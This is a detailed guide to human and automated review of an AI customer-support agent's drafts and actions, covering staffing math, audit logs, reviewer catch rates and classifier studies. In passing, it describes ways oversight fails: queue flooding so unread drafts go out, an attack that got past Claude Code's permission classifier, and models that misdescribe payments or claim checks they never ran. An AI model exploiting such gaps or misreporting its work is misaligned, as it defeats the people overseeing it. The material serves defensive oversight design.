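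In the support platform Front, a rule built from the *Block outbound messages rule template* checks a message when someone tries to send it and returns it to draft if it meets a blocking condition, such as a forbidden email domain. The message can go out only when it no longer meets the condition. This is a useful last check, but it doesn't require anyone else to read the message. If the condition depends on the time of day, for example, a reply blocked at midnight can go out unchanged in the morning. Front designed the rule for messages written by staff, so the retailer would need to test whether it also catches the agent's. The template is available on Front's Enterprise plan and some older plans.

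A simple approval step is easy to build. Sarvia's *Production AI Playbook* offers a template for the automation tool n8n in which a model drafts a support reply and a person approves or declines it. Every reply waits for a person, so the retailer would need to add its own rules to send routine ones automatically.

### The audit log

The gateway should record enough for someone to reconstruct each decision later. Here is a possible entry for the customer whose leaking mug stained her carpet:

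| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | "We're sorry about your carpet. We will pay $60 towards cleaning." |
| Evidence | $18 mug, delivered four days earlier; no previous refunds; records read at 10:42 |
| Matched rule | None; closest template is damaged goods, version 3 |
| Tier | Review |
| Reviewer and decision | Reviewer 14 edited it at 11:05 because the customer hadn't sent a photo or a quote |
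| Final text | "We're sorry about your carpet. Please send us a photo and a quote for cleaning." |
| Result | Sent at 11:06, with the message's reference number |

AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, reason and time. Webex keeps the original suggestion and any changes, which lets a company see what its reviewers correct. Automatic actions need log entries too, with the template's version number in place of a reviewer. If a template later proves faulty, the retailer can use that number to find every customer who received it.

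The logged evidence should be the values the gateway read, since the order may have changed by the time someone investigates. Cheng and colleagues also suggest keeping the model's reasoning, which can help explain a mistake. The log should label this reasoning as the model's account, because it may describe a check that never happened.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, and access should be limited because the log contains customers' messages. The gateway should write an entry before it acts and add the result afterwards. If the log is unavailable, the gateway should hold the action, because an unrecorded refund would be missing from the cumulative totals.

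## Staffing and running the review queue

The gateway can hold a novel draft indefinitely, but the customer waiting for it can't see why nothing has arrived. The wait depends mainly on the number of reviewers, and adding or removing one can change it by a surprisingly large amount.

### How many reviewers the retailer needs

The offered load is the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time. The retailer receives 150 novel cases an hour, and each takes three minutes to review. That makes 450 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 7.5 people constantly busy.

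Seven reviewers can clear only 140 cases an hour, so the queue grows by ten an hour and reaches 100 by the end of the day. Eight can clear 160, but a line still forms at times because cases arrive at uneven intervals and some take much longer than three minutes. Eight reviewers have so little spare time that the line shortens slowly.

The Erlang C formula, which Agner Krarup Erlang derived for telephone exchanges, estimates how long a case waits for a reviewer on average. *High order steady-state diffusion approximations* (2020) sets out the assumptions: cases arrive at random at a constant average rate, identical reviewers take them in order, and handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The formula also assumes that nobody gives up waiting.

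Let *a* be the offered load, *n* the number of reviewers and *s* the average handling time. As long as *n* is greater than *a*, the calculation is:

1. *T* = (*a*ⁿ / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *a*)
2. *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … , with the last term being *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!
3. Chance that a new case has to wait: *C* = *T* / (*S* + *T*)
4. Average wait: *W* = *C* × *s* / (*n* − *a*)

With nine reviewers, *T* is about 1,241 and *S* about 1,197, so *C* is 0.51. The average wait is 0.51 × 3 / 1.5, or about one minute.

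| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | Nearly certain | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 8 | 94% | 81% | 4.8 minutes | 35% |
| 9 | 83% | 51% | 1.0 minute | 4% |
| 10 | 75% | 31% | 0.4 minutes | 0.5% |

These waits don't include the review itself, so with nine reviewers the customer gets her answer after about four minutes.

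If a reviewer costs $25 an hour, or $250 a day, adding a ninth saves customers about 5,700 minutes of waiting a day, at roughly 4 cents a minute. A tenth would save only about 980 more, at 26 cents a minute. Nine is a reasonable choice, and it costs $1.50 per case, leaving 50 cents of the assumed $2 for the cost of delay. The retailer needs all nine at their screens, so even one uncovered lunch break would leave it with eight.

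### Peaks, hang-ups and repeat messages

Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, in *Telephone Call Centers*, describe traditional models of this kind as very valuable but fundamentally limited. One problem is that the models assume a constant arrival rate. According to *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2010), the busiest hour can be well above the daily average, and arrivals vary more than a model with fixed rates allows. If 200 novel cases arrived between noon and one o'clock, nine reviewers would clear 180 and start the next hour with 20 still waiting.

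When customers give up waiting, the queue gets shorter for everyone else. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a heavily loaded call centre where the average time to answer fell from 8.8 seconds to 3.7 because 3.1% of callers hung up. A review queue doesn't automatically shorten this way, because the draft reply stays in the queue when a customer closes the chat. She probably still wants an answer by email.

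A waiting customer may also write again. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (2013) treats repeat calls as an addition to the arrival rate. If one in ten of the retailer's waiting customers asked "Any news?" and each message created a new case, arrivals would rise to 165 an hour and the average wait would rise from 1.0 to 2.9 minutes. The gateway should add such messages to the customer's existing case.

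The formula is good enough for a first estimate. For a more precise one, the retailer could simulate its queue from its own records. *RehearsalBench* (2026) does this with call-centre data, including how often callers try again within 24 hours.

### How much time AI drafts save

The three-minute review is an assumption, and so is the idea that working from a draft is quick. The best-known evidence on AI suggestions is now rather old. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a large software company that introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies to technical support staff, who could use, edit or ignore them. The data covered 5,172 staff and about three million chats. Staff got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those with the assistant to those still waiting for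 it.

Access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The average chat, previously 43 minutes long, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and staff also handled more chats at once. The gains were largest for new and less skilled staff. Those with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled staff became barely any faster, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

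Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the comparison, although a small randomized pilot gave similar results. The assistant helped most with relatively rare problems, which is encouraging for a queue of novel problems. But it made no suggestion when it had too little training data, so the study provides little evidence about drafts for questions nobody has asked before.

A later experiment found much smaller savings. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of 5,940 fairly new support staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution. Across 2.56 million chats over four weeks in early 2024, access shortened the average chat by only 1.1%, about six seconds. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but came back with the same problem just as often. Staff used the suggestions in only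 about a fifth of chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have shortened the average chat by 4.2%.

Part of the difference arises because Alibaba's chats averaged under eight minutes and followed standard procedures, which left less time to save. Ratings for the best-rated fifth of staff fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these staff switched between simultaneous chats, which would matter less for reviewers who see one draft at a time.

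Neither study measured people approving drafts from an agent that was already running the conversation, so the retailer should time its own reviews before hiring anyone. If reviewers got through 15% more cases an hour, eight could do the work of nine. If each review became only 1.1% shorter, customers would still wait about four minutes with eight reviewers. If each review took four minutes, the load would be 10, and nine reviewers would fall steadily behind.

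### How the queue overloads

A small fall in coverage has a large effect on the queue. If the share of novel requests rises from 25% to 30%, reviewers receive 180 cases an hour, a fifth more than before. That is exactly enough work to fill nine reviewers' time, so a team of nine can never catch up after a busy spell and the queue keeps growing. With ten reviewers, the average wait would be about 2.0 minutes.

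A product fault could easily cause a bigger jump. Suppose a bad batch of mugs brings 100 extra complaints in an hour, none of which fits a template. Nine reviewers clear 180 of that hour's 250 cases, leaving 70, so a customer who writes at the end of the hour waits about 23 minutes. Even if the extra complaints then stop, the backlog takes over two hours to clear.

A policy change can also create a backlog. If the retailer suspends an outdated returns template that handled 600 requests a day, the queue receives 210 cases an hour and is 300 cases behind by closing time.

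An attacker can overload the queue with unusual questions. Thirty an hour would use up all the spare capacity of nine reviewers. The retailer can limit how many cases each account may have waiting, but it can't easily distinguish an attacker with many accounts from a lot of puzzled customers.

Review also matters most at these times, because after a new fault or policy change the agent is more likely to draft a false explanation, as Cursor's bot did, and to give it to many people.

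### Choosing a response to overload

| Response | Effect on reviewers' work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Priority by harm | Changes the order | Minor questions may wait for hours |
| Holding message | Fewer repeat messages | A missed deadline annoys customers further |
| Callback | Moves work to a quieter time | There may be no quieter time |
| Fewer features | Fewer cases | Some customers lose a useful service |
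| Approval by timeout | Fewer cases | Nobody reads some of the riskiest drafts |

Reviewing the cases that could do the most harm first is simple and effective. For example, with eight reviewers on duty, moving the most serious fifth of cases to the front would cut their average wait from 4.8 minutes to about 22 seconds and raise the average for other cases to 6.0 minutes. Ordinary code can set the priority from the amount of money and the type of action, and raise it for words such as "injury". Customers will learn to write "urgent", so that word alone shouldn't count. Cases should also move up as they age, or the least serious ones might never get an answer.

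With a callback, the customer doesn't have to wait in the chat. Staff should call the number in her account, because one typed into the chat could belong to a thief. A call may take longer than approving a draft, so callbacks suit complicated cases better than short questions.

Turning off features reduces the review work. During the mug crisis, the agent could stop giving product advice and link to the help pages instead. Better still, staff could write one accurate reply about the faulty mugs and turn it into a temporary template. Writing a good template would probably take much less time than the five hours needed to review 100 separate drafts.

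Under approval by timeout, the gateway sends any draft that nobody has reviewed within, say, 15 minutes. This keeps waits short, and drafts rarely time out on quiet days. With the returns template suspended, however, the gateway would send about 300 drafts a day unread. At the usual 8% error rate, 24 of them would be wrong and cause $1,920 of harm. Three extra reviewers would clear the backlog for $750. The real error rate could be much higher after a policy change. An attacker could also flood the queue and wait for a dangerous draft to go out.

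Wrong answers to trivial questions do little harm. If the retailer has measured that risk and accepts it, it should always send those replies automatically, not just when the time for review runs out. Any other draft should expire unsent when its time runs out, and the case should go to another member of staff.

### Holding messages

A holding message is a template like any other. The retailer's might read: "Thank you for your question about order [order number]. A member of staff is checking it, and we expect to reply by [time]. You can close this chat and we'll email you." It goes out once a draft has waited 30 seconds. Each case gets one holding message, plus an update if the retailer is going to miss the stated time.

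Software should calculate the wait time, because the model might invent one. With 60 cases ahead and nine reviewers clearing 180 an hour between them, the wait is about 20 minutes, so the retailer could promise half an hour in the message. The message should leave out the outcome, because "We're arranging your refund" would commit the retailer to a decision the reviewer hasn't made yet.

Some cases need a different message. If a customer says that a stranger has got into her account, the retailer should immediately send her instructions for locking it, without waiting for a reviewer to approve them.

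### Live chat, email and handover

Customers notice a four-minute wait in live chat but not by email, where the same silence doesn't seem like a fault, so the retailer can review chats first. If half of its novel cases came by email, eight reviewers could answer chats after an average wait of 34 seconds while emails waited about nine minutes, and the retailer might not need a ninth reviewer.

Reviewers can either approve drafts or take over the conversation. Approving a draft is quicker for a single unusual question, but it works badly when the customer keeps replying, because each new draft goes back into the queue and may reach a different reviewer. The retailer's figures are based on one action per request. If novel cases typically needed two reviewed messages, the load would double to 15. A person should usually take over after a second novel draft.

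Taking over a chat takes more time. In Ni and colleagues' data, staff spent about 4.7 active minutes on each chat. At that rate, the retailer's 150 cases an hour would keep about 12 people busy instead of 7.5. But some customers, such as the woman whose groom has died, need a conversation.

At Alibaba, the customer stays in the same chat when a person replaces the chatbot, and the employee sees the customer's order history and earlier contacts. The retailer's reviewers should also see the actions the agent has already taken, its draft, and why the gateway held it. These facts should come from the log, since a summary by the model could leave out a refund or invent one. The gateway must block the agent from sending while the employee is in charge, or the customer may get two different answers.

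### What customers say about waiting and automation

Most surveys find that people want a human to be available. In a Gartner survey (2026), 87% of customers said companies using generative AI for service must provide access to a human agent. A survey by Metrigy (2026) of 503 adults in the US and Canada found that they were growing more accepting of AI but overwhelmingly preferred dealing with people.

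Companies that sell customer service software tend to report findings that suit their products. Verint, which sells automation, surveyed 5,000 US consumers and concluded that unresolved problems frustrate people more than AI does, according to SalesTechStar's *New Verint Survey Reveals Rising Customer Service Expectations*. That conclusion is plausible, but it is harder to believe Verint's finding that 79% would switch to a competitor after one bad experience, because many people who say they would switch won't.

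Twilio (2025), another vendor, surveyed 4,800 consumers and 457 business leaders and found a 31-point gap between customers' satisfaction with conversational AI and leaders' estimates of it. Over 70% of the consumers claimed they could identify an AI agent, but 90% failed to do so. If that is roughly right, the retailer can't rely on customers noticing when a person takes over, and should tell them.

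None of these findings shows how many minutes a customer will wait for a reviewed reply. The retailer can estimate this from its own chats, but averaging only the waits of customers who left would make customers look too impatient. The estimate also has to include customers who got an answer, counting their waits as minimums because, as *RehearsalBench* notes for phone calls, they would have waited longer.

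A company also needs enough staff to offer customers a human. In another survey by Gartner (2026), 31% of service leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. Turnover is also a problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year. At that rate, the retailer would have to replace five or six of its nine reviewers annually.

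### Privacy when people step in

A customer may tell a bot things she wouldn't knowingly tell a stranger. Meta ran into this problem in September 2026 while testing Muse, its personal AI agent, which can phone businesses on a user's behalf. Meta had contractors make some of the calls, according to *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. In some tests, human callers raised the success rate to 95–98%, from an unstated lower rate for the AI. Meta used people partly because businesses kept hanging up on the AI, according to Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse’s phone calls?*

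This was an internal test, and Gulf News' *Meta tests humans to handle some calls* cautions against assuming that people secretly handled all public calls. Meta had turned the feature on for about half of its employees, who could opt out. Some objected that contractors might hear sensitive details, and one wrote that Meta was "one bug away" from leaking unnecessary information to them. Another read in a transcript that the caller had made a racist reference. A Meta vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosure was "a miss" and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now.

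Meta said that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that it would release the feature only with proper disclosures. According to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI*, Meta had also told employees that the contractors were extensively trained to keep data safe, but some doubted that training was enough, and others said testers didn't always know beforehand that a person would make their call. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a worry that the test would make Meta's AI look inadequate. A company with that worry has a reason not to disclose its use of human staff, which makes the privacy problem worse.

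Staff in the retailer's review tier also read customers' messages, and novel messages are more likely than tracking requests to mention an injury or a death. The chat window should therefore say at the start that staff may read the conversation. If customers learn this only from the holding message, they will already have written the sensitive part.

Reviewers still need enough information to judge a draft. Someone checking an offer to clean a carpet needs the order, the photos and any earlier refunds, but not the customer's card number or her messages from last year. The screen can hide such details by default and let a reviewer open them after giving a reason, which the gateway logs. If the retailer uses contractors, it can keep cases about injuries, deaths and stolen accounts for its own trained staff, but those cases will wait longer when few of those staff are on duty.

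## How well human reviewers catch bad messages

A reviewer can approve a bad draft even with the order, the photos and the customer's message on one screen. The retailer's reviewers need to catch about 31% of the wrong drafts to cover the cost of reviewing. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people approving an AI agent's commands caught less than half that share of the bad ones.

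### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command. In auto mode, a classifier checks the commands instead and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares user approval with auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

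The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the commands that the classifier also missed.

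Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone proves little. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they pay more attention when deciding about the whole job. They may also reject a plan because they want something added, so 39% isn't the rate at which they catch bad plans.

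Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety software had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the difference.

These results all come from the company that makes the classifier. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and they were approving commands in the middle of another task, whereas approving drafts is a support reviewer's whole job. An offer to clean a carpet is also easier to read than a line of code. The company didn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 13.6% is a warning about frequent, repetitive prompts, but the retailer shouldn't use it to forecast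 results for its own queue.

Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't make them safe. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Other tests of the classifier

The classifier's results vary greatly with the task. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

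Ji, Li and colleagues had tested an earlier version that April and got far worse results, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits on what the agent could touch were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. More than a third of all actions were file edits that the classifier never examined. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarms on ordinary traffic, and Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different kind of work.

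Attackers can also find cases that a test set leaves out. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that none of the 720 attacks in an evaluation Anthropic commissioned succeeded, but later that August a researcher reported one that worked in three or four of every five runs. The samples were small.

A similar classifier for support drafts might catch a reply that contains another customer's address but miss an overly generous refund when the refund policy is vague.

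### Doctors checking drafts to patients

Some doctors now review AI-drafted replies to patients, a task much closer to customer support than approving code is. In a 2025 simulation, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory gave 20 practising primary-care doctors 18 drafts to review and edit. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

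Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that when doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing four errors, at least 65% missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Five doctors noticed a child's emergency. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

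The doctors were qualified and were reading ordinary sentences, but they caught no more than 35% of the cases of any one error. The exact percentages aren't reliable, because the study used 20 doctors, four errors and invented patients. At a 35% catch rate, each of the retailer's reviews would save about 24 cents. The two most dangerous drafts were wrong because they left something out, which a reviewer could notice only by comparing the draft with the patient's message. Delta's passenger would likewise have needed the booking record to find the error in her reply.

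In live use, doctors seem less willing to send the drafts they are given. In a pilot reported by Physician's Weekly, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts, and the time they spent reading or writing did not change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also finds that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

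A Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). The AI's drafts often missed clinical context, and correcting them could add to a doctor's work (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, Patient Care Online, 2026).

None of these live figures measures how often reviewers catch bad messages. A doctor who ignores four in five drafts may still miss an error in one she uses. She can also easily write her own reply, while a support reviewer handling 16 or 17 cases an hour may not have time to.

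### Automation bias and habituation

Automation bias and habituation probably explain many of these misses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even the first draft a reviewer reads that day. Habituation means paying less attention to something after seeing it many times without consequences, so it builds up over a shift or over months.

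*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes another problem, anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A review queue creates this problem because the reviewer starts from a finished draft. The paper also describes what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and become worse at stepping in when it fails. At the retailer, staff who no longer answer routine questions may gradually forget the policies they need to judge unusual ones.

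*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found signs of habituation among 400 people over 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

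The agents may have improved over those seven months, which would have justified approving more of their code. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They think habituation is a better explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, but reviewers would also comment less if they found fewer faults.

Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

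### Fewer cases, but harder ones

Tiering could reduce habituation because reviewers see 1,500 varied cases a day instead of 6,000 that are mostly alike. Errors are also more common in the review tier, where 8% of items are wrong, compared with about 2.4% of all items.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 cases. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each case until it reaches 20%. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it is an argument for selective review and not evidence about people. On the same curve, each of the retailer's nine reviewers would reach the 20% floor in less than four hours.

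In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model approved eight acceptable actions and left the other ten to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the overreaching ones. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. The session took about 11 minutes, though, which left little time for people to grow used to the prompts.

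| People being tested | Bad items among those they reviewed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Doctors | 4 of 18 | 35% or less for each error |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan's participants, asked about selected actions | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

Except in the last row, people caught a larger share of bad items when those items were more common. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish a cause, but people may well search harder when they expect to find something. About one in 12 of the retailer's novel drafts is wrong, a rate between those the testers and the doctors faced.

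Novel cases are also harder to judge. When a customer asks about a bug nobody has diagnosed, the reviewer may have no more information than the model, and a polished draft can make that hard to notice. A reviewer who assumes a warm, clear reply is correct will make mistakes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small study in which GPT-3.5's replies to patients scored higher than doctors' for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy.

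The coding studies mostly concern repetitive approvals, so they are better evidence against reviewing every message than against reviewing only novel ones. The doctors' simulation is better evidence about reading drafts, but it used common questions. None of these studies tested people on drafts that answer questions nobody had asked before, so the retailer will have to measure how often its own reviewers catch bad drafts.

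### What to put on the reviewer's screen

A reviewer should see what will happen if she approves a draft. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that edit files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command without its effect. The retailer's screen could show "Pay this customer $60, more than three times the price of the mug" above the draft about the stained carpet. Ordinary code should write that line from the proposed action and the order record, because a manipulated model might describe the payment as routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers expect attackers to use harmless-looking summaries to mislead reviewers in this way.

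Each factual claim in the draft should also have its source beside it. A reviewer of Cursor's false reply would have seen a sentence about a login policy with no source beside it. The screen should show the relevant passage instead of a link, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The reviewer still has to read the passage, because a real policy can appear beside a claim it doesn't support.

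The gateway can highlight anything that departs from policy, such as a refund larger than the order or a promised delivery date. People sometimes forget even their own rules. In Yan's experiment, one group set general rules in advance and could choose to decide some actions case by case. In 56 cases, participants had to decide on an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24. Showing the rule at the moment of decision might have changed some of those answers. But highlighting may also lead reviewers to skim everything that isn't highlighted, including errors that no rule covers.

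Giving reviewers more information can also backfire. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. Four or five facts chosen for the type of case are probably more useful to a reviewer than the customer's full history.

If reviewers must give a reason only when they reject a draft, approving takes less effort than rejecting. Requiring a reason for approvals too would slow them down, which is partly the aim. But at 15 seconds each, reasons for all 1,500 cases would take more than six hours of work a day, and reviewers would soon paste in the same phrase. The retailer could require a reason only when someone approves a highlighted draft. For serious cases, such as a claim for an injured hand, the screen could reduce anchoring by hiding the draft until the reviewer has written what she thinks the company should offer.

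These ideas are sensible, but the studies above didn't test any of them as remedies. The retailer can try each one with half of its reviewers and compare how many errors each half catches.

### Session limits, planted errors and second reviewers

With nine people on duty, each reviewer reaches 50 cases after about three hours. Anthropic's results suggest that attention may be poor by then. Mitchell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both propose rotating reviewers, though neither group tested it. The retailer could move people to phone callbacks or template writing for part of each shift, which would also keep their knowledge of the policies fresh. Shorter sessions alone won't fix a low catch rate, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

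Yu and colleagues also suggest auditing long runs of approvals. If 8% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error would approve a given run of 50 without a correction only about 1.5% of the time. Such a run is a good reason for a supervisor to reread some of the drafts, though it doesn't prove the reviewer was careless.

The retailer can measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by planting known errors. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The retailer could add 30 faulty drafts a day, based on old requests so that no real customer is waiting for the answer. Reviewing them would take 90 minutes a day in total. If reviewers caught 60% of the 210 drafts planted in a week, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points for the whole team but about 20 for each reviewer. Judging individuals fairly would take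 about three months.

Drafts planted to test reviewers must resemble real mistakes. A misspelled product name is easy to find and would make the catch rate look too high. It is better to reuse errors that reached customers, including omissions. The gateway must block a planted draft even after the reviewer approves it, and the screen should immediately show her what she missed. Planted errors also make bad drafts more common, which may itself keep reviewers alert. Staff should know about the practice, or they may see it as a trap.

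A second reviewer is worth paying for only when the expected harm is large. If two reviewers each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. They probably aren't independent, as Anthropic's testers and classifier weren't. A second reviewer who knows a colleague has approved the draft may also relax, so the second reviewer should decide without seeing the first decision. Suppose a mistaken account closure costs $2,000 and 0.5% of closures are wrong. After a first reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes, the expected harm is $4 per closure. A second reviewer who caught 60% of the rest would save $2.40 for a $2 review, but one who caught only 30% would save $1.20, less than the review costs. For an injury claim with an 8% chance of a $2,000 mistake, even the weaker second reviewer would save about $19.

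### Automated review before human review

The retailer could also have a second model check what the agent proposes. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, tested this on service agents by dividing the work among three models. The Navigator keeps a written record of what the customer wants, which limits apply and what remains to be done. The Operator talks to the customer and proposes actions. The Director, usually a stronger model, reviews a proposed action only if it would change something, such as an order, and then approves the action, sends it back for revision or stops it.

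The researchers ran the system on simulated retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark τ-bench. They used several small and medium-sized models for the first two roles and GPT-5.1 as the Director. Averaged over four of those models, the rate of failures caused mainly by policy violations fell from 20.6% to 9.2% in retail and from 31.7% to 10.5% for the airline. Failures caused mainly by misreading what the customer wanted fell less, from 20.7% to 10.8% in retail and from 18.5% to 15.2% for the airline. GPT-5.1 also sorted the failures by cause, and people who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 91.

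The written record accounts for some of the improvement. Without a Director, it raised the share of retail tasks completed from 41.2% to 50.0%, but the agent's changes were about as accurate as before. Adding the Director made them more accurate. When GPT-5.1 played all three roles in retail, 91.5% of the changes were correct, compared with 86.6% when it worked alone. About one change in 12 was still wrong after automated review, though stronger models are now available.

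With a stricter Director, the retail agent made more accurate changes but completed fewer tasks. If the retailer sent the stopped actions to staff, customers would wait longer instead of being refused.

Yang and colleagues didn't compare the Director with human reviewers, so their results don't show that it could replace them. The Director also checks only actions that change a record, so it would have let a reply about an invented login policy go straight to Cursor's customers. The retailer would need to extend the check to the text of replies, where fewer facts are available to compare. Like the retailer's other model-based checks, this one should only be able to hold a draft back.

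A checker can make human reviewers less careful. Suppose the retailer's reviewers catch 60% of the 120 wrong drafts a day, or 72. The retailer then adds a checker that flags half of the wrong drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of those. If they read the unflagged drafts as carefully as before, they catch 90 wrong drafts in all. But if they assume unflagged drafts are safe and catch only 10% of the errors there, the total falls to 60, fewer than without the checker. The checker helps only if reviewers still catch more than 30% of the unflagged errors. The retailer can measure that rate by planting errors that the checker has already passed.

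## Testing the system and moving actions between tiers

Planted errors measure how well the retailer's reviewers catch mistakes, but they don't measure how often the agent makes them. So far the retailer has only assumed that 0.5% of its templated sends are wrong. It should test that figure before any templated sends reach customers, and keep testing afterward because products, policies and models change.

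### Launching in five stages

Langfuse's *Customer support chatbot*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software for AI systems, follows an invented company through a launch. Its bot first answers old tickets, then drafts replies for staff, and finally answers customers directly. The retailer can add a silent run and a small automatic release:

| Stage | What happens | What must be true before moving on |
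|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent handles old tickets in a copy of the retailer's systems | No reply reveals another customer's data, and staff have explained and fixed every wrong choice of template |
| Silent run | The agent processes live requests while staff answer them, and the gateway sends nothing | Coverage stays near 75% for two weeks, and the gateway reads the same records as staff |
| Drafts for staff | Staff edit and send the agent's drafts | Staff rarely correct facts, they catch well over 31% of planted errors, and a few templates pass the promotion rule |
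| First automatic sends | A few low-risk templates, such as tracking links, run without review | A month of audits shows no rise in errors, and staff have practised stopping a template |
| Wider release | The retailer adds templates one at a time | Each new template passes the promotion rule |

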